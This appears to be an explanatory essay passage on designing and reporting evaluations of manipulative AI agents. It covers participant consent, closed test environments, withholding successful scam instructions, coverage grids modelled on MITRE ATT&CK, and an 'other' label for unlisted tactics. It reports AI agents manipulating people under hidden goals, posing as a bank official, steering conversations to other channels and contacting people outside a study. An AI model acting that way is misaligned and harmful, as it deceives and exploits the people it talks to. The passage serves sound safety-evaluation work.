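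Consent is harder because people who know exactly what the agent will try are no longer a fair test of it. In the experiment with AI phone calls, the strongest warning more than halved disclosure. A common compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the study will withhold some information and may include false statements, let them leave at any time without losing their pay, and allow them to withdraw their data once they know the truth. Simulated phishing exercises at work are a poor model for consent, since employees often haven't agreed to take part. The secret should be a code made up for the study, never a real password.

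Consent covers only the participants, but an agent with an email account or open internet access could contact someone who has never heard of the study, as the AISI incident showed. Tests that give the agent tools should therefore run in a closed environment, where messages can reach only participants or simulated people. Staff should also be able to stop a conversation that distresses someone.

These limits affect what the results mean. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the non-explicitly steered model not to invent misinformation or deceive participants. Its propensity of 8.8% is therefore the rate for a model with a hidden goal and a rule against deception, and a model without that rule might manipulate more. In simulation, an evaluator could run the non-explicit cells both with and without the rule, but tests on people would have to keep it. An agent that obeys the rule can't pose as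 a bank official, so a human test of authority would measure how often the agent breaks the rule, and the evaluator should say so when reporting the results.

Publishing everything would make the study easy to repeat, but it could give fraudsters instructions that work. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because what other researchers need is the grid, the label definitions, the control conditions, the outcome measures and the number of people in each group. None of the cards, petitions or cue definitions from the DeepMind study would help anyone run a scam. The evaluator can withhold the exact instructions and the most successful transcripts, describe the tactics by category, and share the rest with researchers who agree to conditions on its use.

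### Reporting what the tests covered

Security teams already publish and compare coverage in this way. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a large public table of how attackers behave. The table lists techniques, such as phishing, under "tactics", ATT&CK's term for an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a network. Teams colour in the techniques they can detect, which makes the gaps in their defences easy to see.

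A well-known weakness of these maps is that a coloured cell may rest on one easy test. A company might colour in phishing after its filter blocks an email with a familiar malicious attachment, even though a phishing link or phone call would still get through. Readers can't tell this cell from one the team has tested fifty ways. Teams also have an incentive to fill the easiest cells first, because every cell adds the same amount to the total.

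A grid for persuasive agents would have the same problem if each cell held only a tick. A more useful entry would give the number of stories, the number of simulated conversations, how often the agent used the tactic, and the result of any test on people with its margin of error. An empty cell also needs an explanation, because it is reassuring if the agent can't use the tactic, but not if the evaluator ran out of money or the test would have been unethical.

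A coverage figure depends as much on the total it is measured against as on the cells tested. The 15 pairwise cells include 100% of the pairs, 56% of the three-way combinations and 8% of all cells. A developer could truthfully publish any of these percentages as "coverage", so readers need all three.

### Behaviour that fits no cell

Some of an agent's behaviour will match none of the five tactics. In earlier experiments, for example, the simulated scammers tried to move the conversation to another channel, and the political chatbots made many factual claims. If the judge has to choose from a fixed list, it will either force such behaviour into the nearest category or ignore it.

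The judge therefore needs an "other" label, with a short description of what the agent did, at what point in the conversation, what it knew about the person and which tools it used. A second reader who hasn't seen the first description can say whether an existing label would fit. A behaviour that recurs, or that has serious consequences even once, should get its own label. The evaluator then has to apply the new label to old transcripts. Otherwise, a newer agent could seem more manipulative than its predecessor only because the list of labels has grown.

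The size of the "other" category shows how much of the manipulation readers found the taxonomy doesn't cover. If they judge 200 conversations to be manipulative and 30 of them fit no tactic, that share is 15%. If the share is high, the evaluator should use the next round of testing for open-ended tasks before filling more of the grid. A low share is less conclusive, because readers who have spent weeks looking for five tactics may overlook a sixth.
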